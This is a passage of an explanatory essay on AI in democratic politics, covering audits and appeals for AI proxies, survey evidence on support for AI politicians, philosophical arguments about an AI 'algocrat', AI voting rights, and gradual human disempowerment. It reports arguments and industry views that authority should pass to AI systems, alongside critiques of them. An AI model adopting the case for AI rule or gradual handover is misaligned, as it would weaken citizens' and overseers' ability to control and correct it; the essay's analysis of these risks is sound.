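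Auditors need access that companies don't usually give. Davies and Bearman identified five measures that would help outsiders judge whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable way to monitor it. None of the three leading American developers reported all five, and most of what they did report came from their own tests. Davies and Bearman recommend another review by an independent organisation or by evaluators who work inside the companies. Somebody must also have the power to act on an audit's findings, for example by suspending a proxy before the next vote if an auditor finds that it misrepresents conservatives.

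Logs would let auditors reconstruct a decision. They should record the model version, its instructions, the documents it received and any human changes. An AI office-holder's logs could be mostly public, apart from personal data and trade secrets. A proxy's logs threaten the secret ballot, so its owner should control them, and auditors should use logs from volunteers or anonymised samples.

The right to appeal to a human is probably the most important remedy against an AI office-holder's decisions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that people accept judges partly because they can appeal judges' decisions and hold judges responsible for misconduct. In the school bus case, a person who opened the certificate would have seen the mistake in a minute.

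An appeal is worthless if the person hearing it approves whatever the system decided. Rymon warns that people can make up justifications for automated decisions they don't understand, and can lose the skills they need to oversee the system. The people who hear appeals should therefore see the original documents before the system's conclusion, and decide some cases without the system. The city should also publish how often they overturn the system's decisions. If they never do, the council should send them some cases with known errors to see whether they notice.

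## What the public says it would accept

The share of people who would give AI a role in political decisions ranges from about 4% to 75%, depending on the question and the country. In a widely reported 2021 survey by Spain's IE University, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to AI. Lechterman, who works at the university, cites it as evidence of broad public support for AI in politics. The wording of this and later questions suggests that support is weaker than it looks.

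### IE University's surveys

For *European Tech Insights 2019*, IE University surveyed 2,576 adults in eight European countries in January 2019, asking how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands, though with only about 300 respondents per country, each national figure could be off by six points.

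The 2021 survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, including China and the United States. IE University announced that over half of Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with algorithms, but according to CNBC's paraphrase, the survey asked only how people would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Someone who would accept just ten AI members in a parliament of 600 could have answered favorably, as could someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians.

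Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that about 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. The other 69% of Britons opposed it, so the survey either offered no "unsure" option or left those answers out.

It would be easy to conclude that European support doubled in two years, but the two surveys asked different questions in different sets of countries. National figures, including those that NBC Washington carried for Spain and Italy, show sharp rises in some countries and almost none in others:

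| Country | In favour in 2019 (AI makes important decisions) | In favour in 2021 (AI takes some seats) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) asked about something closer to an AI proxy. Respondents imagined an app that uses their political opinions to suggest candidates they might like, then answered the question, "Would you trust this app to vote for you if it were possible?" Overall, 21.2% said yes. Support was 34.8% among people aged 18 to 24 and 8.8% among those over 65. By country, it ranged from 7% in the United Kingdom to 33.1% in Poland. Euronews reported that the survey covered more than 3,000 people in ten countries (Davies, 2024).

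In the university's October 2025 survey of 3,010 adults, again in ten countries, 90.3% said they would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss, according to IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025). The survey didn't ask about AI politicians. Some who chose the human may not have believed that an AI boss could be flawless, but those who took the question at face value were willing to accept worse decisions to have a person in charge.

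### Better decisions, but not for me

The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on the public's constitution for a chatbot, also runs online surveys called Global Dialogues. Each survey includes about 1,000 people from 50 to 70 countries, who also vote on each other's ideas. The project has asked in several rounds whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives.

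Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 38% agreed in the fourth round, in May 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports the same figure for the sixth round, that August. In the ninth round, 36.6% agreed. Agreement hardly changed while AI systems improved a great deal, which suggests that people weren't mainly judging what the technology could do.

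The Collective Intelligence Project's summary of 2025, *How the World Lives with AI*, puts agreement that AI could make better decisions at 37%. The project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58%, but this is probably a mistake. In the fourth round, 58% was the share of people who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% who trusted elected officials.

People can believe that AI could make better decisions without wanting it to make them. In the ninth round of its survey, which had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project asked how people would most like their community to handle decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues but leaves the decisions to them.

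The 3.7% who chose AI are weak evidence that people prefer human representatives, because only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them and most people wanted to make the decision themselves. Of the about 12% who would delegate it, almost a third chose AI, which is fairly close to the share who thought AI could do better than their representatives.

Participants were also less comfortable with AI the more it replaced them in a discussion. About 31% would let an AI generate their arguments and 27% would let it represent those arguments, but only 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place. This suggests low acceptance of AI proxies that deliberate alone, at least among people who have never used one.

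These figures don't describe the world's population. In the ninth round, 67% of participants were under 35, and all of them needed reliable internet access. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) compared seven earlier rounds with the world's population and found a good match by gender and continent, but a poor one by country, gender and age combined. About 66% of the sample would have to be moved to other country, gender and age groups to match the world's population.

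The ninth Global Dialogue's younger sample probably raises its support for AI. In the 2024 IE survey, about 34% of people under 35 trusted an app to vote for them, compared with 21% of all respondents. If the IE survey had included the same share of young people as the Global Dialogue, its overall figure would have been close to 30%.

### Is AI advice easier to accept than an AI decision?

People do seem to accept AI more readily when a human keeps the final decision. The 2024 IE survey asked whether people were comfortable with AI making six kinds of official decision, and let them choose between full automation and human supervision:

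| Decision | Fully automatic | With human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting job seekers to jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare benefits | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding on parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

For every decision, at least twice as many people chose supervised AI as full automation. But even supervised AI didn't get majority support for visa or parole decisions, where a mistake can take away someone's home or freedom. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 70.6% of participants thought AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than humans, and 65.8% thought the same about deciding the rules everyone lives under.

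Experiments are better than polls at isolating the effect of AI's role, because researchers can change that role and keep everything else the same. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports a preregistered online experiment that varied how much of the European Union's policymaking an algorithm did. Participants judged the existing arrangements, a hybrid of these with AI, and decisions based on AI alone. They rated three kinds of legitimacy:

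- Input legitimacy: how democratic the arrangement is. The existing arrangements scored highest.
- Throughput legitimacy: the quality of the process. The existing arrangements and the hybrid did not differ.
- Output legitimacy: the quality of the results. Again, the existing arrangements and the hybrid did not differ.

AI alone came last on all three. Adding AI to human decisions made them seem less democratic, but not worse in other ways. The experiment took place before most people had used an LLM, and participants judged descriptions of a system that had never made decisions for them. When Anthis and colleagues let people try such arrangements, participants were also least satisfied when a single AI decided.

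AI can face resistance even when it has no vote. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025 about discussions run by either humans or AI. People were less interested in taking part in the AI-run discussions and expected them to be worse, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call an "AI penalty". But participants in Gelauff and colleagues' 2023 study, who had used an automated moderator, rated their discussions about as highly as those with a human moderator. The studies differ in other ways, but some of the penalty may disappear once people have tried the system.

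People's trust in a decision also depends on what they can see of it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences with a policy issue. An interactive display then shows these experiences next to the AI's prediction of how much support each policy has. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased trust and made the decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. The experiment did not compare AI with human decision-makers, so it supports explaining decisions better, whoever makes them.

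### Why the answers vary so much

The usual explanation for support for AI politicians is distrust of human ones. IE University's 2019 report suggested this. Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) quotes Oscar Jonsson, who led the centre behind the 2021 survey, on a "decades long decline of belief in democracy". The large gap between trust in chatbots and trust in elected officials fits this explanation. So does another result from the ninth Global Dialogue, in which nearly half of participants said a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing.

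But distrust can't be the whole explanation. In 2019 support was highest in the Netherlands, where trust in government was high by European standards, and much lower in Spain and Italy, where it was low. In 2021 Spain and Italy were well ahead. The change of question may explain this, because an offer of fewer politicians probably appeals most where people distrust the ones they have. Views of AI also matter. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. This matches the low support for AI lawmakers in the United States and Britain in 2021.

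Many people also have no firm opinion. In the same nine-country survey, between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know when asked about AI's merits. If such people have to choose yes or no in a poll, small changes in wording can change the result a lot. The 2021 question included both the idea of fewer politicians, which might attract them, and the idea of an AI with access to their data, which might put them off.

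A better survey would ask about one change at a time and include an option for people who are unsure. It would also describe the system, including who runs it and who can overrule it. Researchers could randomly give half the respondents a version in which a human makes the final decision to see how much support that adds.

### Why AI candidates did worse than AI in polls

In 2021, 31% of Britons favoured giving some seats in parliament to AI. Three years later, AI Steve won 0.3% of the vote in Brighton. If Brighton voters shared the national view, about one in a hundred of those who favoured the idea voted for AI Steve.

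The poll and the election measured different things. Poll respondents could imagine any AI they liked, perhaps one that was wise, neutral and free of party politics, while voters in Brighton were offered a particular avatar linked to a businessman and a new party. Respondents also gave up nothing by saying yes, whereas people who voted for AI Steve gave up the chance to help a stronger candidate win. AI Steve had little to offer people who wanted fewer human politicians, because a human would have held the seat.

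The polls therefore probably overstate how many people would choose an AI representative in practice, and the election results probably understate how many are open to the idea. Researchers could get a more useful figure by asking voters to choose between two invented candidates who differ in party, experience and whether they promise to follow an AI system. The results would show how much the promise raises or lowers support for a candidate from a party the voter already likes.

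### Popularity and the right to decide

Polls can be evidence that people accept an authority. Acceptance matters in practice because a government will struggle to enforce decisions that most people reject. It is also the standard for symbolic representation.

Acceptance in a poll doesn't authorise an AI system to hold office, even if 75% of a country tells a survey company that they want an AI minister. The respondents wouldn't know which model the government would use, how often it made mistakes or how they could remove it, so their answers would also fall well short of informed consent. A referendum on a specific system could provide authorisation, but even a large majority wouldn't prove that the system treated the minority fairly.

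Unpopularity does not settle the question either. Courts sometimes make decisions that most people dislike, and few people think this alone takes away their right to decide. Better information could change voters' minds if they rejected AI judges because they wrongly believed the judges were inaccurate, but it would not answer the objection of voters who wanted a human to decide.

In the 2024 IE survey, 86.5% of citizens wanted governments to get their approval before using AI for services such as tax and welfare, compared with 54.5% of a small sample of public servants. Yet 60.9% of citizens weren't aware of their government using AI in public services.

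## Whether democracy needs human decision-makers

Some people would want humans to make political decisions even if an AI system made better ones. Whether they have a good reason depends on why democracy is valuable, and philosophers disagree about that.

### If only results matter

Many arguments for democracy are based on its results. Democracies tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully and make people richer. Philosophers called instrumentalists think such results are what justify democracy.

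Lechterman tests the instrumentalist view with an imaginary ruler, the "algocrat", an AI system that has read everything ever digitised. It knows what citizens want but acts on its own judgments about justice and the common good. If it reliably governed better than elected politicians, and its makers had solved the problems of bias and hacking, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept its rule. Lechterman writes that handing over power would then be "a moral obligation".

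People's lack of time makes the argument more attractive. *Habermolt* points out that human attention is the basic limit on deliberation. If a million people each spoke about one law for three minutes, the speeches would last almost six years without a break, while an AI system could read a million opinions in a morning. Citizens' assemblies need less time because they invite only a few dozen people, but Low and Duys note that several weekends is a lot to ask even of them, and that most people are never invited.

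According to Lazar and Manuali, Paul Burgess (2022) also takes a fairly favourable view of AI politicians. He uses four hypothetical cases to consider whether technology could improve democracy and the rule of law.

One difficulty for this argument is that people disagree about what counts as a better result. Suppose an AI system would cut hospital waiting times by a third but raise taxes by 5%. Whether that is better government depends on how people weigh health care against income, and elections are partly a way to decide that. But this reply only partly answers the argument, because almost everybody wants fewer famines and fewer wrongful convictions. Instrumentalists already use such measures to argue that democracies do better than dictatorships, so a system that beat elected governments on all of them would be a serious problem for their theory.

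Lechterman also doubts that current chatbots could do the job, because politicians negotiate, manage staff, sit on committees and attend ceremonies as well as vote and answer questions. That is a good reason not to elect a chatbot now, but the case for human government should not depend on it, since AI agents keep getting better at long and varied tasks.

Other philosophers value democracy because it treats people as equals. They argue that giving some people more political power than others implies that those people are wiser or matter more. Lechterman isn't sure this argument works against an algocrat, which isn't a person, wouldn't live among its subjects and would receive no privileges. Its rule might not make any citizen inferior to another.

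This assumes that no human controls the algocrat. If a company or a ministry could change its instructions, the people there would be the real rulers. If nobody could change them, the public could not correct or remove the algocrat. The remaining option is for all citizens to control the system equally, through elections or referendums, but the country would then still be a democracy, with an AI doing work that ministers and officials do now.

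Another argument is that people would feel alienated from laws they had no part in making, even good ones. Slater's argument about authorisation rests on a similar idea of autonomy. Lechterman takes the alienation argument seriously but is unsure how much weight it should have, because many people might give up their say in exchange for a much more just society. Many people also feel alienated already, like the Global Dialogue participants who thought their view would change nothing.

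Lechterman concludes that defenders of democracy need a firmer justification than good results, and that its value may have several sources, but not that democracy is obsolete.

### Testing AI representatives against six values

Lazar and Manuali take this broader approach and judge uses of LLMs by six values that democracy serves:

- Equality: everyone has an equal right to contribute to decisions about how the state uses its power.
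- Authorisation: citizens control those who act on their behalf and can hold them to account.
- Participation: people have the opportunity to practise civic virtue by taking part in politics.
- Conciliation: opponents find compromises, and losers have a clear reason to accept defeat.
- Transformation: people change their political views by engaging with each other.
- Collective intelligence: decisions improve because they draw on what many people know.

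They consider equality, authorisation and participation valuable in themselves, so better results couldn't make up for their loss. At the time of writing, they thought LLMs couldn't yet predict people's views reliably, but they also considered what would follow if LLMs could.

AI proxies do fairly well on equality and authorisation. Each citizen keeps one vote and can take it back from her proxy, and someone working two jobs could have as much say as a retired lawyer. Some people's proxies may be more accurate or persuasive than others', though the state could reduce the difference by offering everyone the same model. An AI office-holder does worse on both. Voters could authorise it in a referendum and renew its mandate regularly, but its designers would still have influence that other citizens lacked.

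Lazar and Manuali argue that nobody can develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent. This seems right, but the value they describe lies in the opportunity to participate, which a citizen with a proxy still has. She could let her proxy handle fishing quotas and spend the time she saves campaigning for a new school. The evidence on how people use proxies is discouraging, since few of Habermolt's users ever revised what their proxies wrote. An AI that held office would remove some of these opportunities, because nobody could run for its post.

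Conciliation is harder for both. Losers have little reason to accept an LLM's verdict if nobody can inspect how it was reached, though a public vote count partly solves this. Proxies could also compare thousands of versions of a bill in an afternoon, which might help opponents find compromises. But Lazar and Manuali doubt that politics is short of proposals. They suspect that people in a real conflict would quickly sort the AI's proposals by political side, whereas in most of the experiments they reviewed, participants had little at stake and were willing to compromise.

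Lazar and Manuali object that a proxy built from a survey treats a person's opinions as fixed. A designer can fix this by surveying them again. But Lazar and Manuali also think it is valuable in its own right for people to meet their opponents and see the issue from the other side, and this is harder to replace. An AI office-holder would leave people free to argue with each other, but they would have less reason to do so if their conclusions changed nothing.

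AI looks strongest on collective intelligence, because one system can draw on more knowledge than any cabinet. For proxies, the case is more complicated. The best-known mathematical argument that groups decide well is Condorcet's jury theorem. It applies to yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

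0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if 101 AI proxies run on one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Lazar and Manuali therefore ask whether proxies would think as differently from each other as the people they represent do.

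Lazar and Manuali also argue that human politics produces new knowledge. Opponents look for facts that embarrass each other, and people active in public life come up with new policies. Proxies that only add up existing opinions would do neither. Lazar and Manuali accept that agents might do both in a well-designed "virtual political sphere", but this would take much more than predicting people's votes accurately.

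### Should AI stay out of formal decisions?

Lazar and Manuali conclude that LLMs should have no place in formal democratic decisions. They argue that a procedure for settling conflicts should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They think majority voting meets this standard if a constitution protects minorities and basic rights, but that LLMs may never meet it.

They are more hopeful about informal public debate, where people follow the news, discuss it and put pressure on their leaders. LLMs could explain government services to people who struggle with the national language, help moderate online discussions, or rank social media posts to discourage extremism. There is also evidence that conversations with LLMs can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories.

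The argument against letting an LLM issue verdicts is convincing, but it is less clear that informal uses are safer than a proxy with a vote. The law could require an audit of every voting proxy and let its owner switch it off. A chatbot that explains a bill to 50 million people might influence many more votes without any such checks. Lazar and Manuali accepted that there is no sharp boundary between formal and informal politics. They wrote that LLMs weren't yet trustworthy enough for informal roles, though they expected developers to be able to train and test them for these roles.

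### Can an AI agent be a partner in deliberation?

In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly asks what people may lose and gain when machines become their partners in democratic deliberation. One possible loss is a shared stake in the outcome.

At a public meeting about whether the bars on a street should close at midnight, one resident may live above a bar where another works. Both will have to live with the council's decision, and they will probably see each other the next day. An AI agent can argue for either side, but it won't lose sleep or wages whatever the council decides. Lazar and Manuali suspect that deliberation works partly because people face each other and are somewhat accountable to each other, which makes them more willing to compromise. They acknowledge that this is disputed and that some supporters of online deliberation think it works just as well.

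A defender of proxies can answer that the bar worker has a real stake even if she sends someone else to explain it. This is why people accept lawyers and interpreters as speakers. An AI agent can also answer questions for longer than most neighbours would, and someone who would never go to a public meeting might question it for an hour at home.

This answer works as long as some of the people affected are listening. If the bar worker sends a proxy but the resident upstairs attends in person, he may learn why the late shift matters to her. If both send proxies, the proxies may reach a sensible compromise, but the neighbours learn nothing about each other.

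### Politics as a way of forming citizens

If deliberation is valuable partly for what people learn from it, better decisions can't fully make up for its loss. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* makes this argument by distinguishing two purposes of civic life. One is to collect people's preferences and turn them into decisions. The other is to form citizens by giving people practice in taking responsibility together.

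In ancient Athens, the Assembly was open to all citizens. It met about 40 times a year and voted on wars, taxes and laws. A council of 500, chosen by lot, set its agenda, and most citizens served a year on it at some point. Professional administrators would have been faster, but taking part taught Athenians how to govern. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, thought juries had a similar benefit. A judge would be quicker and make fewer legal errors, but serving on a jury teaches people to take responsibility for their decisions.

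On this view, almost all projects that use AI to improve democracy serve only the first purpose. They record preferences in more detail and combine them more efficiently, which makes it harder to notice that citizens do very little themselves. Cosmos Institute thinks AI could help people start taking part, for example by explaining a planning document or bringing neighbours together, but thinks no AI system could give them the experience of sharing responsibility for a decision.

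The best reply is that most citizens already delegate nearly everything. Someone who votes every four years and never attends a meeting gets very little practice in governing, and she would lose little of it if an AI replaced her member of parliament. Representative democracy exists partly to spare people this work, as Cosmos Institute acknowledges. Practice also doesn't guarantee good decisions. The Athenian Assembly voted for a massacre at Mytilene, though it reversed the decision the next day. Only about a tenth of the people living under Athenian rule were full citizens.

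But some people do govern themselves today, as jurors, local councillors and school board members. Civic formation is therefore a good reason to keep humans in these roles, even if an AI system would make fewer mistakes. It is a weaker reason to keep them in a national ministry, where very few citizens will ever work.

### A narrow idea of democracy

People also learn politics by joining groups, but these groups receive little attention in research on AI proxies and facilitators. Farrell and Han (2025) argue in *AI and Democratic Publics* that this research relies too heavily on deliberation and sortition. Sortition means choosing people at random so that together they resemble the population. The participants discuss an issue, reach a conclusion and disband. Farrell and Han think this model leaves out the competition for power between lasting groups such as parties, unions and churches.

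Parties and other lasting political groups help keep democracy stable. A party that loses an election accepts the result partly because it might win the next one, and groups that expect to meet again have a reason to bargain. Members of a randomly chosen assembly lack these incentives because they don't expect to serve together again.

One of their examples is the algorithm that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys, which David Robinson studied in *Voices in the Code* (2022). The weight it gives to factors such as age can determine who lives. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to make room for patients and donors' families. Together they took ten years to agree on an algorithm most of them could accept. By then they had become a community that could work together despite its disagreements.

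Another is ISAIAH, a Minnesota organisation that brings together Muslim centres, churches, rural white working-class people and hundreds of child-care centres. These groups want different things and keep negotiating with each other. In 2023 ISAIAH was a core part of the coalition that won a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

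In a companion essay, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell (2025) uses Pitkin's idea of descriptive representation to explain why AI developers like random samples. A sample that resembles the public provides information about what the public thinks, and making it more accurate is the kind of problem engineers enjoy. But nobody has authorised its members to decide anything, and they don't have to answer to anyone afterwards. Farrell's example is OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic control of AI, whose results didn't bind the company. Farrell believes many of the people involved are sincere, but points out that companies and governments can ignore a sample's inconvenient conclusions.

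The criticism applies to AI proxies too. Much of a nurse's political influence comes from acting together with other nurses, such as by going on strike. A digital twin may predict her opinions perfectly, but it can't strike, and a million accurate proxies that each represent one person don't replace a union.

However, lasting groups also leave people out. A home carer who works alone may have no union, and group leaders don't always share their members' views. Proxies could give unorganised people some influence. Groups could also use AI agents, for example to work out what their members would accept before a negotiation. Farrell and Han admit that they exaggerate the contrast between the two approaches to make their point. They also accept that occasional deliberation can add to ordinary politics, and they consider the Habermas Machine a new and potentially important kind of representation.

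### Could an AI system be entitled to its own vote?

AI proxies and office-holders would act for people. Whether an AI system could ever have a right to take part in democracy on its own behalf is a separate question. Theorists usually decide who should have a say by one of two principles. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone who has to obey the decision.

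Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) that being affected by a law or subject to it isn't enough to qualify an AI system for a vote. A building law affects lifts, in a sense, but that doesn't give lifts a claim to vote. They argue that the system would also have to be a moral patient, something that can be harmed or benefited for its own sake, or an agent of the relevant kind. Being intelligent or useful wouldn't qualify it.

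Even a system that met these conditions might not be entitled to a vote. Animals can suffer and young children have interests, but democracies protect them by law and let adults speak for them rather than giving them a vote. AI systems can also be copied, so a company could win any election by starting more copies of a model if each copy had a vote. If all the copies shared one vote, somebody would have to decide whether an updated model was still the same voter.

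Giving AI systems the right to vote would also weaken one of the main arguments for letting them hold office, that they can be impartial because they have nothing to gain. If an AI system had interests important enough to deserve a vote, it would have a stake in decisions about issues such as electricity prices or the regulation of AI. The public would then have to worry about the system's conflicts of interest, as it does with human politicians.

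### Losing control without choosing to

The citizens in Lechterman's thought experiment know they are giving power to an algocrat. People might also lose control through many small decisions, none of which seems important. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, after a 2025 paper of that name by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

A town council might start by using AI to summarise letters from residents. Two years later the system might also rank planning applications, then draft the decisions, and eventually propose the budget because it already has all the information. Each step would save money and pass easily. The council would never vote on whether AI should run the town, but its members would end up mostly approving documents they couldn't have written.

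Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI does most of the work, governments could need their citizens less and have less reason to listen, even if elections continue. Competition makes it hard for one place to refuse automation, since a town that does may have higher costs than its neighbours.

Tocqueville saw something similar in France before the revolution. As Cosmos Institute describes it, the monarchy had gradually taken over local affairs and abolished most provincial assemblies. When the revolution came, people had to govern themselves but were out of practice.

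Everyone already depends on systems they don't understand, and no single person understands all of modern medicine or finance. But the specialists who understand the parts are people, who can explain them, refuse to cooperate or warn the public. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years all humans "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

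Some people who build AI seem to expect it to take control from humans, though they don't want it to. In a lecture later published as the essay *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies, and urged the audience to reject this view. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recalls an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who said that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative. One executive's impression and an anonymous remark are weak evidence of how common this belief is. If it is common, it matters because people who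 think a loss of control is inevitable are less likely to try to prevent it.

Gradual loss of control is hard to oppose one step at a time, because each step may be reasonable. A council could instead review all its uses of AI together every few years. For each use, it would ask whether its staff could still do the work themselves and what would happen if they had to.

### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

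AI companies began to argue about this in public in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They said some employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

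Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

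Leaders of rival companies supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that gains in efficiency or security would never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which might also be faster than democracy. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks.

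Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei.

Altman has publicly called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei has also publicly opposed letting AI govern. These statements are not strong evidence of what the companies will do, because the companies all sell products that automate decisions and face a growing public backlash against AI. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public for the first time only a week earlier.

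The comparison with self-driving cars is also weaker for government than for medicine or transport. Statistics can show that a car is safe enough to drive itself because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but they can't show that an AI system has set the right tax rate.

Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction is useful but can be hard to apply. Matching a donated kidney to a patient under agreed rules is a task, and an algorithm already does it. Deciding how much a patient's age should count is a political choice, which is why doctors, patients and families argued about it for ten years. If an AI system proposed new weights for factors such as age every month and a committee always approved them, the system would in effect be making that choice, even if everyone still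 called its work a task.
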